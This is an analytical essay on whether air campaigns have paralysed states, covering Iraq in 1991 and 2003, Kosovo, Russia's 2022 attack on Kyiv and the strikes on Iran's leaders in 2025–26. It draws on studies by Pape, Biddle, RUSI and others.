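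When coalition troops attacked on the ground on 24 February, they found many Iraqi tanks intact and empty. They took about 86,000 prisoners out of perhaps 200,000 to 222,000 Iraqi soldiers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey described the Iraqi heavy divisions as "essentially paralyzed or demoralized" by air power and gave this as a main reason the ground war was so short. The divisions could hardly move, reinforce one another or counter-attack.

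This was a kind of paralysis, and the Iraqi army, unlike the Iraqi state, fails the second test. But paralysing the army took more than five weeks and most of the coalition's strikes, and the coalition attacked it directly, which Fuller and Warden had both hoped to avoid.

### Withdrawal, escape and the uprisings

On 25 February Saddam ordered his forces to leave Kuwait, and the order reached III Corps. This suited the coalition, which wanted the Iraqis out.

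Much of the Iraqi army escaped. Iraq kept 2,254 of the 6,555 tanks and armoured personnel carriers it had brought to the theatre. The CIA counted 842 tanks among them, including at least 365 T-72s, the model that equipped the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops. Some Guard divisions had been close enough to the border to leave in fairly good order before Bush stopped the war on 28 February.

Bush had publicly called on Iraqis to force Saddam out, and in early March Shia Muslims in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled. Saddam's government lost control of most of the country's provinces for a time. Then the Republican Guard and army helicopters crushed the uprisings, killing tens of thousands of people. The regime could still find, direct and supply loyal troops, even though its army had just collapsed.

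The coalition's official aims were to get Iraq out of Kuwait, restore the Kuwaiti government, protect American citizens and make the Gulf more secure. It achieved the first three. The planners had also hoped to weaken Saddam's hold on power, and they did so for a few weeks, but he ruled for another twelve years. Musings on Iraq's *Review the mother of all battles* (2024), a review of Woods's book about the same records, says that Saddam believed he had won.

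### Warden, Pape and Biddle

Warden and Deptula credit the victory largely to paralysis through parallel attack, and some captured material supports them. A map for 15 February in a secret Iraqi history of the war omits the huge American force that had gathered in the desert to the west, ready to go round the Iraqi flank. Before the bombing started, Saddam knew that American vehicles were using the road along which that force later moved. He lost sight of it afterwards, which is the kind of blindness Boyd described. But this may simply be because Iraq could no longer fly reconnaissance aircraft and the coalition had worked hard to make an attack from the sea look likely.

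The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that the attacks on Iraq's leaders failed and those on its army succeeded. In his view, bombing persuades a government by showing that its military plan cannot work. Saddam planned to inflict heavy losses on the coalition if it tried to retake Kuwait, and air power wrecked the army he needed to do so. Pape's best evidence is that, a few days before the ground attack, Iraq accepted a Soviet proposal to leave Kuwait. It's unclear how firm this decision was, because Iraq had attached conditions to its earlier offers and Bush did not trust this one. The timing slightly favours Pape, because Iraq moved towards the Soviet proposal in the week after the Al Firdos bombing, when strikes on leadership targets were at their lowest and attacks on the army were continuing.

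In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle instead tried to explain why fewer than one in 3,000 coalition soldiers died, a surprisingly low rate for an attack on a large army. He pointed out that the bombing had left many Republican Guard units able to fight, and that some did. On 26 February, at a place the Americans called 73 Easting, a few companies of American cavalry destroyed a Guard brigade and lost a single vehicle to Iraqi fire.

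Biddle argues that advanced weapons do more damage to an enemy that makes mistakes. The Guard had heaped sand around its tanks instead of digging them in, which made them easier to see and did not stop American shells. It had also posted no proper lookouts, so its crews had almost no warning. The Americans had thermal sights that worked through a sandstorm. In a computer simulation of the battle, Biddle varied these conditions one at a time. American losses rose steeply when the Iraqis prepared their positions properly, and also when the Americans had no thermal sights. Neither technology nor Iraqi incompetence alone would have produced such a lopsided result.

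The simulation depends on its assumptions and covers only one battle. A defender of air power could reply that some of the Guard's mistakes may have resulted from weeks of bombing, which left its troops tired, short of supplies and afraid to move. But digging in tanks and posting lookouts are basic skills, and the Guard had months to do both before the bombing began.

Biddle best explains why so few coalition soldiers died, and Pape best explains what broke Iraq's plan. The claim that the coalition paralysed the Iraqi state is the weakest of the three, because the state kept functioning and the coalition aimed only about 3 per cent of its strikes at leadership, communications and electricity. Warden could fairly say that nobody had tried his original plan, but then the war could not have validated his theory either. Tighe, Hill and McIntyre add in *A Decision for Strategic Effects* that striking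 similar targets did not produce the same results in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo.

### Deaths after the power failed

The coalition took some care to avoid killing civilians with its bombs, and Bush had pressed his commanders to limit deaths on both sides. The bombing killed perhaps 3,000 civilians, far fewer than the Allied raids on Germany or Japan. But without electricity, pumping stations and treatment plants stopped working. Raw sewage ran into the rivers people drank from, and diarrhoea and other infections spread among young children.

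Alberto Ascherio and colleagues (1992) published the best-known estimate of the consequences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In August 1991, interviewers visited households across Iraq and asked mothers about the births and deaths of some 16,000 children. Since the war began, children under five had died at about three times the rate of the previous five years. Applied to the whole country, that increase implied roughly 46,900 extra deaths between January and August.

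The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte (1993) estimated that 205,500 Iraqis died from the war and its aftermath. She attributed 56,000 of these deaths to combat among soldiers, 3,500 to direct attacks on civilians, 35,000 to the uprisings and the other 111,000 to people's worsening health after the war. Her figure for soldiers is higher than most later estimates.

Neither study can isolate the effect of the power cuts. The United Nations had imposed sanctions in August 1990, which restricted imports, including spare parts for Iraq's water plants. The uprisings sent more than a million people fleeing, many into the mountains in cold weather. Ascherio and colleagues found that child deaths rose most in the Kurdish north. Since the power failed nearly everywhere, flight and fighting probably explain part of that difference.

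Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli also questioned the size of the rise. They argued in 2017 that household surveys done after Saddam's fall show no major increase in child mortality after 1990, and concluded that his government had rigged a well-known 1999 survey that did show one. This undermines the very large death tolls that people once attributed to sanctions over the 1990s. It is weaker evidence against the estimates for 1991, because surveys that average deaths over several years can hide a sharp rise lasting a few months.

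Even so, if the loss of electricity caused only a tenth of the 111,000 deaths that Daponte attributed to poor health, it killed about three times as many civilians as the bombs did.

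## What did shock and awe achieve in Iraq in 2003?

The United States, with Britain as its main ally, invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American troops took Baghdad on 9 April. Television reporters called the opening bombardment "shock and awe", a phrase from a 1996 study by Harlan Ullman, a former naval officer who had taught strategy, and James Wade, a former Pentagon official. Their study group included Charles Horner, the general who had sent Warden home from Saudi Arabia in 1990.

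### Frightening an enemy into giving up

Ullman and Wade (1996), in *Shock and Awe*, called their doctrine Rapid Dominance. The attacker would strike so fast, and in so many places, that the enemy's leaders would see no point in resisting. This required four things:

- near-total knowledge of the enemy, one's own forces and the surroundings
- speed
- brilliance in carrying out operations
- near-total control of the surroundings, including what the enemy could see and hear

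Warden wanted to make resistance physically impossible, whereas Ullman and Wade aimed mainly to break the enemy's will to resist. They still expected to destroy weapons and headquarters, but mainly for the effect on the people who saw it. They thought that if the effect was strong enough, both sides might lose relatively few people.

Ullman and Wade hoped that, in extreme cases, shock and awe could match the effect of the two atomic bombs on Japan without using nuclear weapons. They wrote that the Japanese were ready for suicidal resistance until the bombs fell, and then gave up because they could not comprehend such destruction from a single aeroplane. Their account leaves out the Soviet Union's entry into the war in the same week. The bombs also killed a great many people, so it is doubtful that an attack meant to spare lives could cause the same terror. Ullman and Wade admitted that they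 did not know whether non-nuclear weapons could have this effect at an acceptable cost, or whether a government would order such an attack.

They also listed other ways to produce shock and awe. Roman legions had kept provinces quiet because people expected them to avenge any revolt. Sunzi, in an old story, taught the king's concubines to drill by beheading two of them. Britain's Special Air Service used stun grenades, which leave people unable to see or hear. The Romans needed their subjects to understand what would happen to them, while a stun grenade stops its victims from understanding anything. An attacker who cuts off a government's information may therefore make it harder to convince that government that it has lost.

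Ullman and Wade were more careful than many of those who later used their phrase. They warned that an enemy who survives the first blows may gain confidence, as North Vietnam did when it was bombed, and that the attacker must be able to keep striking. They also said that if the enemy still resisted, ground troops would have to occupy its territory.

### Kosovo in 1999

NATO's next air campaign was much slower than the one Ullman's group had in mind. On 24 March 1999, NATO began bombing Serbia to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, where they were driving out ethnic Albanians. It started with a short list of targets. Tighe and colleagues write that NATO kept its own risks low at first and accepted more as the consequences of failure grew more serious. *What Happened to Shock and Awe?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) reports that Donald Rumsfeld, a former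 defence secretary who had been loosely involved with Ullman's group, complained that gradual bombing does not "shock, and awe, and alter the calculations" of an enemy.

In May, NATO blacked out much of Serbia by attacking its power grid, first with conductive threads like those used in 1991 and later with explosives. Milošević accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, and the bombing stopped a week later, after 78 days. In a study for RAND, an American research institute, Stephen Hosmer argued that Milošević gave in because he expected much heavier bombing if he refused. Others give more weight to the growing threat of a ground invasion, or to Russia's decision to support NATO's terms. These pressures built up in the same few weeks, so it is hard to separate their effects.

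The Serbian state was not paralysed. Milošević could still negotiate and command his army, which left Kosovo in good order when he told it to. An officer at the Air Force's doctrine centre later told a magazine that a sudden, massive attack would have been a mistake in Serbia because NATO's members would not have agreed to it.

### Fifty attempts to kill Iraq's leaders

The invasion of Iraq began with a decapitation strike against Saddam Hussein. A CIA source had reported that he was in a bunker at Dora Farm, on the edge of Baghdad. Before dawn on 20 March, two F-117s dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on the farm, and up to forty cruise missiles followed. The farm had no bunker, and Saddam's secretary later said that Saddam had not been there since 1995. The attack killed one civilian and wounded fourteen others.

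American aircraft attacked Iraqi leaders fifty times during the invasion, by the air force's count. According to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, none of these attacks killed the intended target. Human Rights Watch looked closely at four, including the one on Dora Farm, and found that they had killed 42 civilians.

The bombs mostly landed where the crews aimed them, but their targets were based on poor information. American intelligence often located leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres, an area that may contain dozens of houses in a city. On 7 April a bomber destroyed several houses in Baghdad's Mansur district and killed about eighteen civilians, 45 minutes after intelligence reported that Saddam might be meeting his sons there. A Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that the planners had not had time to estimate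 civilian deaths properly.

By mid-November, the Americans and their allies had killed, captured or accepted the surrender of 40 of the 55 Iraqis they most wanted. None of the 40 had died in an air strike. American soldiers found Saddam in December, hiding in a hole near Tikrit.

The threat of air strikes made it harder for Saddam Hussein to govern. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a US military study based on captured documents and interviews with dozens of senior Iraqis, describes how he called a meeting. He sent someone by car to a central office, where each minister kept a small team of trusted junior employees on duty. The team drove to the minister's hiding place and took him to a rendezvous. Presidential guards then drove him to a second transfer point in a car with black curtains, and other guards took him on to Saddam. Nobody could bring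 a phone, a watch or even a pen. These precautions kept Saddam alive but left him with little knowledge of the battle or control over it. The strikes were only partly responsible for this secrecy, because he had long hidden his movements for fear of assassins and coups.

### What Saddam had done to his own army

Saddam thought a coup was the greatest danger he faced. Iraq's army had overthrown several governments, so he built other forces to counterbalance it and one another, including the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and the Fedayeen Saddam, a fanatically loyal militia. He chose commanders for loyalty or family connections, limited social contact between senior officers, and restricted training because an exercise could be cover for a coup. *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, from the US military's DVIDS, mentions that sanctions and a decade of intermittent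 American bombing had also worn the army down.

In December 2002, three months before the invasion, Saddam replaced years of planning with a scheme for defending Baghdad in rings. One division commander said the generals who had to carry it out could take notes but not have a copy. Raad Hamdani, who commanded the Republican Guard corps south-east of Baghdad, deployed his troops on his own authority in February. The security services reported him, and he had to persuade Saddam's son Qusay that he was not plotting. According to Hamdani, moving a single tank out of its barracks counted as a crime in the Guard.

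Saddam also punished people who brought him bad news, so few did. On 25 March the Fedayeen claimed that Iraqis had destroyed 42 American tanks near the city of Karbala. American divisions were going around the southern cities on their way to Baghdad, so local officials could truthfully report that they still held those cities, which made their false claims easier to believe. A committee set up by the defence minister tried to explain how the Americans could appear in so many places. Part of its answer was that Chinook helicopters were carrying heavy tanks, but these tanks weigh more than a Chinook can lift.

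The attackers added to this confusion. On the first day they destroyed or cut off at least 34 Iraqi observation posts, many near the Jordanian border, while special forces crossed the western desert. Saddam's staff also received a Russian report that an American division was on its way to Jordan. Saddam decided the main attack would come from the west. When the American 3rd Infantry Division was about to push through the Karbala Gap, a narrow strip between the city and a lake, he called the fighting there a feint and ordered troops to face west. Hamdani had guessed the American route more than a week earlier. He had secretly sent two battalions to cover the gap, and his superiors had refused him a third.

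This is very close to what Boyd described, since Saddam's orders were based on a false picture and made his position worse. He was badly informed partly because the Americans moved fast and had destroyed his observation posts, but also because his own system had made honest reports rare. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis concluded that his interference contributed more than any other factor to the army's complete defeat. Its evidence comes largely from captured generals, who had good reason to blame Saddam, though many of the captured documents support them. Hamdani would have fought inside the cities, which the Center thinks would have caused many more American casualties without changing the result.

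### The air attack and the ground advance

The strongest evidence for air power is the collapse of the Al-Nida Division, the best equipped in the Iraqi army. Its commander started the war with 13,000 soldiers and had fewer than 1,000 by the time he reached his positions in Baghdad, although the division never fought American ground troops. Most of his men had gone home. He got about fifty of his more than 500 armoured vehicles across the Diyala river. He had hidden one artillery battalion in three places, with the guns in an orchard and the men and ammunition elsewhere. Aircraft hit all three at once. He thought the leaflets mattered because soldiers who saw the bombing then believed what the leaflets said.

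Some Iraqi soldiers were shocked and awed, but they were soldiers whom aircraft had attacked directly. The first strikes on the division had hit only empty headquarters and barracks. The Fedayeen had far worse equipment but weren't awed. They charged American tanks in pick-up trucks, and thousands of them died while doing little to slow the advance.

The American ground advance exposed Republican Guard units to air attack by forcing them to move. Hamdani said his units were fairly safe from the air as long as they stayed still. Another of his divisions, the Nebuchadnezzar, travelled 300 miles south to join the defence of Baghdad and lost over 10 per cent of its men, even though it left its tanks and artillery behind to avoid attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine is therefore only partly right to credit air power with destroying the Guard divisions in the Americans' path, so that the troops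 reached Baghdad without a major battle. When the 3rd Infantry Division reached the Karbala Gap, the Iraqis there had no prepared positions that could hold it for more than a couple of hours.

The timing also surprised the Iraqis. Their generals expected a long bombing campaign before the ground attack, like the five weeks in 1991, but in 2003 the two began almost together. Bombing alone might eventually have dissolved more divisions, as it did in Kuwait, but Saddam was staying in a private house in Mansur and did not plan to resign. His government fell when American tanks drove into Baghdad.

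### Ullman's objection

On 31 March, while the campaign was still under way, Ullman told the *Washington Times* that the Pentagon's shock and awe had been "largely PR". He said there had been no sudden collapse because the chance to kill Saddam at Dora Farm had started the war before every unit was ready, and because the Americans had then held back to see whether Iraqi generals would give up. Rumsfeld, again defence secretary, and General Tommy Franks, the invasion's commander, denied that they had paused.

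Ullman also thought the air force had chosen the wrong targets. It had started with the leadership and worked outwards, as Warden recommended. Ullman would have gone straight for the Republican Guard and the offices of the ruling Ba'ath Party across the country. He thought Saddam might then have quit in a week or two.

The Pentagon's campaign was milder than the one Ullman had described. News reports had predicted 3,000 guided bombs and missiles in the first 48 hours, but the coalition used about 2,000 in the first four days. It mostly spared power and water supplies, and the lights were still on in Baghdad after the first big raid. In January Ullman had told CBS that the attackers should cut off the city's power and water, though he later said he wanted to do minimum damage to civilian infrastructure. The two statements are hard to reconcile, which makes it hard to say what a proper trial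 of his theory would look like.

His prediction about Saddam has a more basic problem. Saddam could not despair at losing his army and party until he knew they were gone, and his subordinates were telling him they were winning. On 8 April, with American troops already in Baghdad, the air-defence command was still reporting successes against enemy aircraft. Heavier bombing would have cut more of his communications and probably left him even less aware of how badly he was losing.

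### Why victory did not bring control

On 3 April the Ba'ath Party leaders in Samawah, a town on the Euphrates, disappeared without telling their guards where they were going. General Yahya al-Ani, a military adviser there, left the next morning and found mobs looting everything in sight, and his guards had to stop them from stealing his cars.

The same thing happened in Baghdad on a far larger scale. Looters stripped most of the ministries, hospitals and the national museum, and for days American troops mostly stood by. Officials stopped going to work, and many no longer had an office to go to. Nobody surrendered on behalf of Iraq, whereas Japan's emperor had ordered his forces to stop fighting in 1945. Saddam had kept so much power for himself that when he went into hiding, he left no deputy whom other Iraqis would obey.

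The Americans had planned to take over a working state. Jay Garner, the retired general who first ran the occupation, expected to keep the ministries going and pay Iraqi soldiers to help with reconstruction. In May his successor, Paul Bremer, instead banned senior Ba'ath Party members from public jobs and then formally dissolved the army. Bremer argued that the army had already dissolved itself, which fits what happened to the Al-Nida Division, and that recalling it would have alarmed the Shia and the Kurds. But his order ended the careers of several hundred thousand men with military training, and he agreed to pay most of them only after weeks of protests.

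Weapons were easy to find because American and British forces had failed to secure large stores of them (Human Rights Watch, 2003). The occupiers also had too few troops to police the country. James Quinlivan of RAND calculated in 2003 that matching NATO's ratio of soldiers to residents in Kosovo would take about 500,000 troops, more than three times as many as were in Iraq. Soldiers trained for combat searched houses and ran checkpoints. According to RFE/RL (2003), researchers confirmed that American troops had killed 20 civilians in Baghdad between May and September, and collected credible reports of 94 deaths that needed investigating.

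Attacks on the occupiers grew over the summer. In August a lorry bomb destroyed the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad and killed its head of mission. The insurgents included former officers, Ba'athists and foreign Islamist volunteers, in many separate groups. Woods and two colleagues from the Iraqi Perspectives Project wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that they had found no national plan for a guerrilla war. If so, breaking Saddam's chain of command sooner would not have prevented the insurgency, and once it had begun there was no headquarters to bomb.

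The United States wanted to remove Saddam, destroy his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and leave behind a stable, friendly government. It removed him in three weeks, and inspectors found no stocks of the weapons. It spent more than eight years fighting to establish such a government. About 140 American service members had died by 1 May 2003, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat, and almost 4,500 had died by the time the last troops left in December 2011. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in those years.

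The collapse of Iraq's government did not make all this inevitable. Germany also had no government when the war ended in 1945, but the Allies had millions of soldiers there and most local officials kept working. In Iraq the attackers had too few troops to replace the government they had brought down, and they dismissed many of the people who knew how to run it.

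## Why did Russia fail to paralyse Ukraine in 2022?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 intending to take over a working state. The Americans had hoped to do the same in Iraq, but they brought down its government without having another one ready. Russia planned to spare Ukraine's power stations and railways, put friendly politicians in charge of its parliament and finish the main fighting in ten days. It expected to be able to annex the country by August.

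The best evidence about the plan comes from two reports by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) draws on captured Russian orders and data from Ukraine's General Staff. Its four writers, two of whom helped to direct the defence, call it testimony instead of scholarship because they could not disclose their sources. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) relies heavily on interviews with Ukrainian intelligence and police officers. Both reports may be slightly too favourable to the Ukrainians, although they also describe serious Ukrainian mistakes.

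### A government that would stop answering

The FSB, Russia's main security service, drew up the plan with the defence minister, the chief of the general staff and a few presidential officials. In the FSB's surveys, Ukrainians seemed uninterested in politics and distrustful of their leaders. The planners concluded that the government in Kyiv was the main obstacle. They expected that once its leaders were gone, pro-Russian Ukrainians would speak up, and Russia could manage everybody else by controlling heating, electricity and money.

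Russia meant to occupy Kyiv within 72 hours. On the first day, missiles and aircraft would hit air defences, headquarters, airfields and ammunition depots. Helicopters would land airborne troops at Hostomel, a cargo airport about 12 miles from the centre of Kyiv, and transport planes would follow with reinforcements to seize the capital. Columns from Belarus and Russia would close in on both sides of the river Dnipro. Other forces would attack from the south and east and pin down the roughly half of Ukraine's army in the Donbas, which had been fighting Russian-backed forces there since 2014.

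The plan relied heavily on agents inside the Ukrainian state. Russia had recruited senior officials, who gave instructions to subordinates, many of whom did not know they were serving Russia. Prosecutors accuse one general in Ukraine's security service of suppressing intelligence about an attack from Crimea. When the invasion began, some agents were to stop answering messages or leave their posts, so that the government would lose touch with its units. Others were to tell local commanders that they were outnumbered and should save their men's lives.

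Watling and colleagues argue that Russia needed only for the government to hesitate while isolated units gave up one by one, though it would have welcomed a national surrender. For example, when the guards at the Chernobyl nuclear plant asked the head of security for instructions, he advised them to surrender, and the Russians took the plant within two hours without a fight. Over the first three days, Russian officers also phoned or texted Ukraine's generals, often people they knew, and almost every Ukrainian colonel received an anonymous message urging him to do nothing.

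Fuller wanted tanks to silence an army's headquarters before the main attack, and Russia hoped that agents would do much the same to a whole state. But the plan fits Fadok's definition of paralysis only up to victory. The FSB had lists of Ukrainians to kill, and others to frighten or put on trial, so although it wanted an easy conquest, it was not trying to spare lives.

### Missiles against sites that had moved

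Ukraine began moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion, and dispersed aircraft and air-defence systems hours before it. The Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12 Battle of Kyiv* puts some of these moves days earlier and adds that one air force commander left decoys behind. About seven hours before the invasion, the army ordered units north to defend Kyiv. Many were still on the road when the Russians crossed the border. One battalion drove about a hundred kilometres through streets full of people trying to leave, and one of its companies had to wait for its weapons because the truck carrying them had broken down.

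In the first 48 hours, Russia attacked about 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 per cent of the mobile ones. Russian missiles struck the most distant targets first and worked back towards the front, which gave the mobile units near the front more time to move. When Russian planners found a unit in a new location, they apparently added it to their target list without deleting the old location. Some missiles hit sites that had not been military for years.

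The strikes still disrupted Ukraine's air defence more than the damage suggests. Many air-defence crews had survived but were out of position and out of touch with one another, and for about a day they could not mount a coordinated defence. Ukraine shot down only 12 to 18 per cent of incoming cruise missiles in the first phase of the war, and later 40 to 60 per cent. Its air defence was therefore partly paralysed, which let Russia's helicopters get through. The defences recovered over the next two days.

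Russian commanders did not notice the recovery because they generally assumed an attack had worked unless they saw evidence that it had not. They relied on pilots' reports, satellite pictures and intercepted Ukrainian messages, and the Ukrainians learned to use all three to deceive them. The Ukrainians photographed wrecked hangars, printed the pictures on sheets and hid aircraft underneath, until the Russians wondered whether Ukraine had underground shelters. Ukrainian crews also announced over the radio that working sites had been destroyed. Meanwhile, Russian aircraft flew without jamming equipment, and Russian air-defence units had orders to assume that any aircraft was friendly, so they let Ukrainian aircraft attack the columns.

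Russia bombed Ukrainian headquarters at almost the same time as its troops crossed the border, so the ground forces had no chance to learn which strikes had failed before advancing. Some reporters missed these opening strikes. The Los Angeles Times' *Battered Ukraine air field was key to Russian plan* (2022) contrasted the invasion with the 2003 attack on Baghdad and reported that Russia had attacked on the ground without bombing headquarters first.

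### Hostomel

Collins, Kofman and Spencer (2023), in *The Battle of Hostomel Airport*, reconstruct the battle from interviews and field research. About 34 helicopters flew low down the Dnipro from Belarus, carrying 200 to 300 airborne soldiers. Ukrainian missiles brought down two on the way. Most of the brigade based at the airport had gone east, leaving about 200 National Guardsmen, largely conscripts and support staff, with rifles, shoulder-fired missiles and at least one anti-aircraft gun. Russia had fired only a handful of missiles at the base, which did little damage. The defenders had parked lorries on the runway.

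The guardsmen shot down several more helicopters and held out for about two hours before they ran short of ammunition and withdrew. By about one in the afternoon the Russians controlled the airport, but they had no tanks or artillery, and the column from Belarus was late. The Modern War Institute puts the planned reinforcements at up to 4,000 soldiers in 41 planes. About 18 planes carrying 1,000 of them had apparently already taken off from Russia when commanders called them back. Nobody outside Russia knows why. Shellfire may have made the runway unusable, or the commanders may have feared for the transports after losing six or seven helicopters.

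That evening the Ukrainians counter-attacked and drove the Russians into the woods. The Ukrainians could not hold the airport against the approaching Russian column, so they blew craters in the runway and left. Russian tanks took the airport the next morning, but transport planes could not land there.

A few hundred lightly armed people had delayed the operation long enough to matter, because the timetable had little slack. The next Russian soldiers had to come by road, and by then the Ukrainians knew their destination.

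### Zelensky stays

Advisers and officials, some of them probably prompted by Russia's agents, urged President Volodymyr Zelensky to leave Kyiv, but he stayed. On the second evening he filmed himself in the street outside his office with his prime minister and senior aides, and told Ukrainians they were all still there. The video mattered more than a speech normally would, because a silent president would have made the Russian messages to his generals easier to believe. He could still reach people. Russia's early cyber attacks mostly targeted government communications, and they had little success apart from disrupting the satellite company Viasat on the first day.

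In the week before the invasion, Ukrainian police and intelligence officers arrested dozens of suspected saboteurs in Kyiv. Russia's support network had rented flats near important buildings for special forces who never arrived. Many agents who had been willing to sell information in peacetime would not help tanks enter their own cities, and broke contact or waited to see who was winning. Russian rumours did cause trouble, especially messages asking people to report suspicious marks on buildings. So many people reported them that the police could not keep up.

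The army and police handed out a reported 25,000 rifles in Kyiv. Military schools formed battalions from their cadets and teachers. A businessman who organised off-road races north-west of the city realised that breaching a dam would flood the river Irpin, which the Russians had to cross. A contact got him a meeting with the general commanding the defence, who approved the idea and gave him an engineer officer and nearly a ton of explosives. The flood turned the river, normally 10 to 20 metres wide, into a lake more than 400 metres wide in places.

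The volunteers helped defend Kyiv, but Zabrodskyi and colleagues attribute the defence mainly to the massed fire of two artillery brigades. The new territorial units had few links with the regular army and at first often got in its way. People who acted without instructions were most useful when someone could use their information to attack, for example when residents reported a Russian column and the artillery shelled it.

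### The paralysed columns

The Russian force advancing from Belarus had a twelve-to-one advantage in numbers, and on the second day Ukrainian commanders seriously doubted they could stop it. It stalled mainly because its soldiers did not know what they had been sent to do. Most units received their orders no more than a day in advance. They had old maps that left out whole towns, and they had not had time to exchange the codes for their radios. Many drove into towns with their weapons unloaded. Columns tried to use the same roads and blocked one another. Some units asked residents where they were, and the residents reported them to the Ukrainian army.

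Ukrainian units the Russians bypassed were often cut off too, but many knew what to do without orders. They had spent eight years preparing for this war, and enemy columns were driving past them. One tank brigade, surrounded at Chernihiv, kept fighting and blocked a main road to Kyiv.

Russian commanders took weeks to find out where their own units were. Most of the brigade-level radio traffic that Ukraine intercepted in March concerned locations, and only 10 to 20 per cent dealt with directing the fighting. This was the kind of confusion Boyd wanted an attacker to cause in its opponent, but here the attacker was confused, mostly through its own actions. In late March Russia announced that it was pulling back from Kyiv, and by 6 April its troops had left the region.

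### Execution, secrecy or a false model?

Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have worked if Russia had executed it competently, and that it came closer to working than most people realise. They see little sign that anyone had asked what to do if an assumption proved wrong, and consider this a much worse error than the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also attributes the failure to poor planning, logistics and readiness, as well as to Ukrainian resistance and Western aid.

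Secrecy explains much of the poor execution, but Russia also gained from it. Ukraine had intercepted Russian soldiers' conversations in Belarus and correctly concluded that they did not expect to go to war. This helped persuade the Ukrainians that the threat to Kyiv was a bluff, despite Western warnings, and they kept their best brigades in the Donbas. If Russia had briefed its soldiers properly, Ukraine would probably have heard about it and moved those brigades.

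Russia's false model of Ukraine also made the execution worse. Because the planners did not expect much of a fight, they sent troops by road in marching order, with supplies for three or four days, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Ukraine won the battle for Kyiv*. Watling and colleagues say the planners assumed that Ukrainian units, like their own, would stop without orders from the top. The planners also went ahead before their agents had created the political unrest that the plan called for, although senior Russian intelligence officials had recommended waiting until the summer.

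Results in other cities help to separate the causes. Russia took Melitopol and Kherson in the south with little fighting. Russian troops there were just as poorly prepared, but Ukraine had posted no major units on the roads from Crimea, and its older air defences in the region were less mobile. In Kharkiv, Russian special forces drove in with light vehicles. When surrounded, they told the Ukrainians that the defenders would soon be the ones surrendering, and the Ukrainians destroyed them. In Mariupol, the Russians expected and prepared for fierce resistance. They captured the city after a long siege, wrecking it with artillery and bombing.

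The plan therefore worked where there was hardly any organised force to paralyse. The people of Kherson did not welcome the Russians, and some demonstrated against them, but unarmed protests could not remove an army. The planners were wrong about public opinion, but their mistake about how soldiers would behave hurt them more, and I would count it as the larger part of the failure at Kyiv.

### The campaign against the power grid

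In February 2022 Russia left Ukraine's power stations alone because it expected to need them. By October it was losing ground and had no prospect of taking over the country soon, so it began to attack the power system with missiles and drones. Warden had wanted to replace slow campaigns like this one, which has gone on long enough to show the effects of steady pressure on infrastructure.

In the first winter Russia mostly hit the large substations that pass electricity from power stations to cities, causing scheduled power cuts across much of the country. Engineers bypassed or replaced the damaged equipment, foreign governments sent transformers, and Ukraine could import some electricity because it had joined the European grid soon after the invasion. By the spring of 2023 the engineers had caught up with the damage, and the scheduled cuts had largely ended.

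In the spring of 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to thermal and hydroelectric power stations, which take much longer to repair than substations. Engineers restored part of the lost capacity, but Russia often struck the same plants again. Ukraine came to depend more on imports and on its nuclear plants, which had supplied more than 60 per cent of its electricity before the war. Russia had captured the largest of these plants but did not bomb the reactors at the others. The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest so far, and many apartment blocks in Kyiv lost their heating in severe frost.

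Russia assessed the damage better than it had in February 2022, partly because agents who had stayed in Ukraine reported on energy sites. It hit its targets and badly weakened the power system, but the government and army kept working, using generators where necessary. Ukraine did not accept Russia's terms in any of those winters.

Warden allowed for exceptions when the stakes were very high or the invader seemed too terrible to surrender to, and both conditions apply to Ukraine. When Russian troops left the towns around Kyiv, Ukrainians discovered that the troops had killed civilians there on a large scale. Zabrodskyi and colleagues write that giving up towns and villages then became politically unacceptable, even where retreat would have made military sense.

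## Did killing Iran's leaders in 2026 paralyse the state?

Russia never reached Ukraine's president, but Israel and the United States reached Iran's leaders in two wars less than nine months apart. Because the second war began with the death of Ali Khamenei, supreme leader for nearly 37 years, it is the best available test of decapitation against a large state.

Early on 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and senior officers. It killed the chief of the general staff, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the head of the Guards' missile force. The Guards are a separate military force that exists to protect the Islamic Republic. Khamenei named new commanders the same day, and that evening Iran fired more than a hundred ballistic missiles at Israel. The killings may have delayed those missiles by most of a day. Four days later Israel killed one of the new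 commanders, and Iran replaced him too. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites shortly before a ceasefire stopped the fighting after twelve days.

The short war encouraged believers in air power. An article in Foreign Affairs (2025) cited it against sceptics such as Robert Pape, who wrote in 1996 that "no strategic bombing campaign has ever yielded decisive results". But after the war Iran still had an intact government, many of its missiles and a stock of highly enriched uranium.

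### The attack of 28 February

On the morning of 28 February 2026, American and Israeli missiles hit the government compound in Tehran without warning while senior Iranian officials were meeting there. According to the John Quincy Adams Society (2026), an American foreign-policy group, the strikes killed Khamenei, the Guards' commander, the head of the National Defence Council, the defence minister and dozens of other senior figures. Israel's air force said it hit 500 military targets in its largest sortie ever and dropped more than 1,200 bombs in 24 hours. Cyber attacks helped cut most of the country off from the internet. After two weeks the Americans had struck 6,000 targets, according to ChinaTalk's *Iran*.

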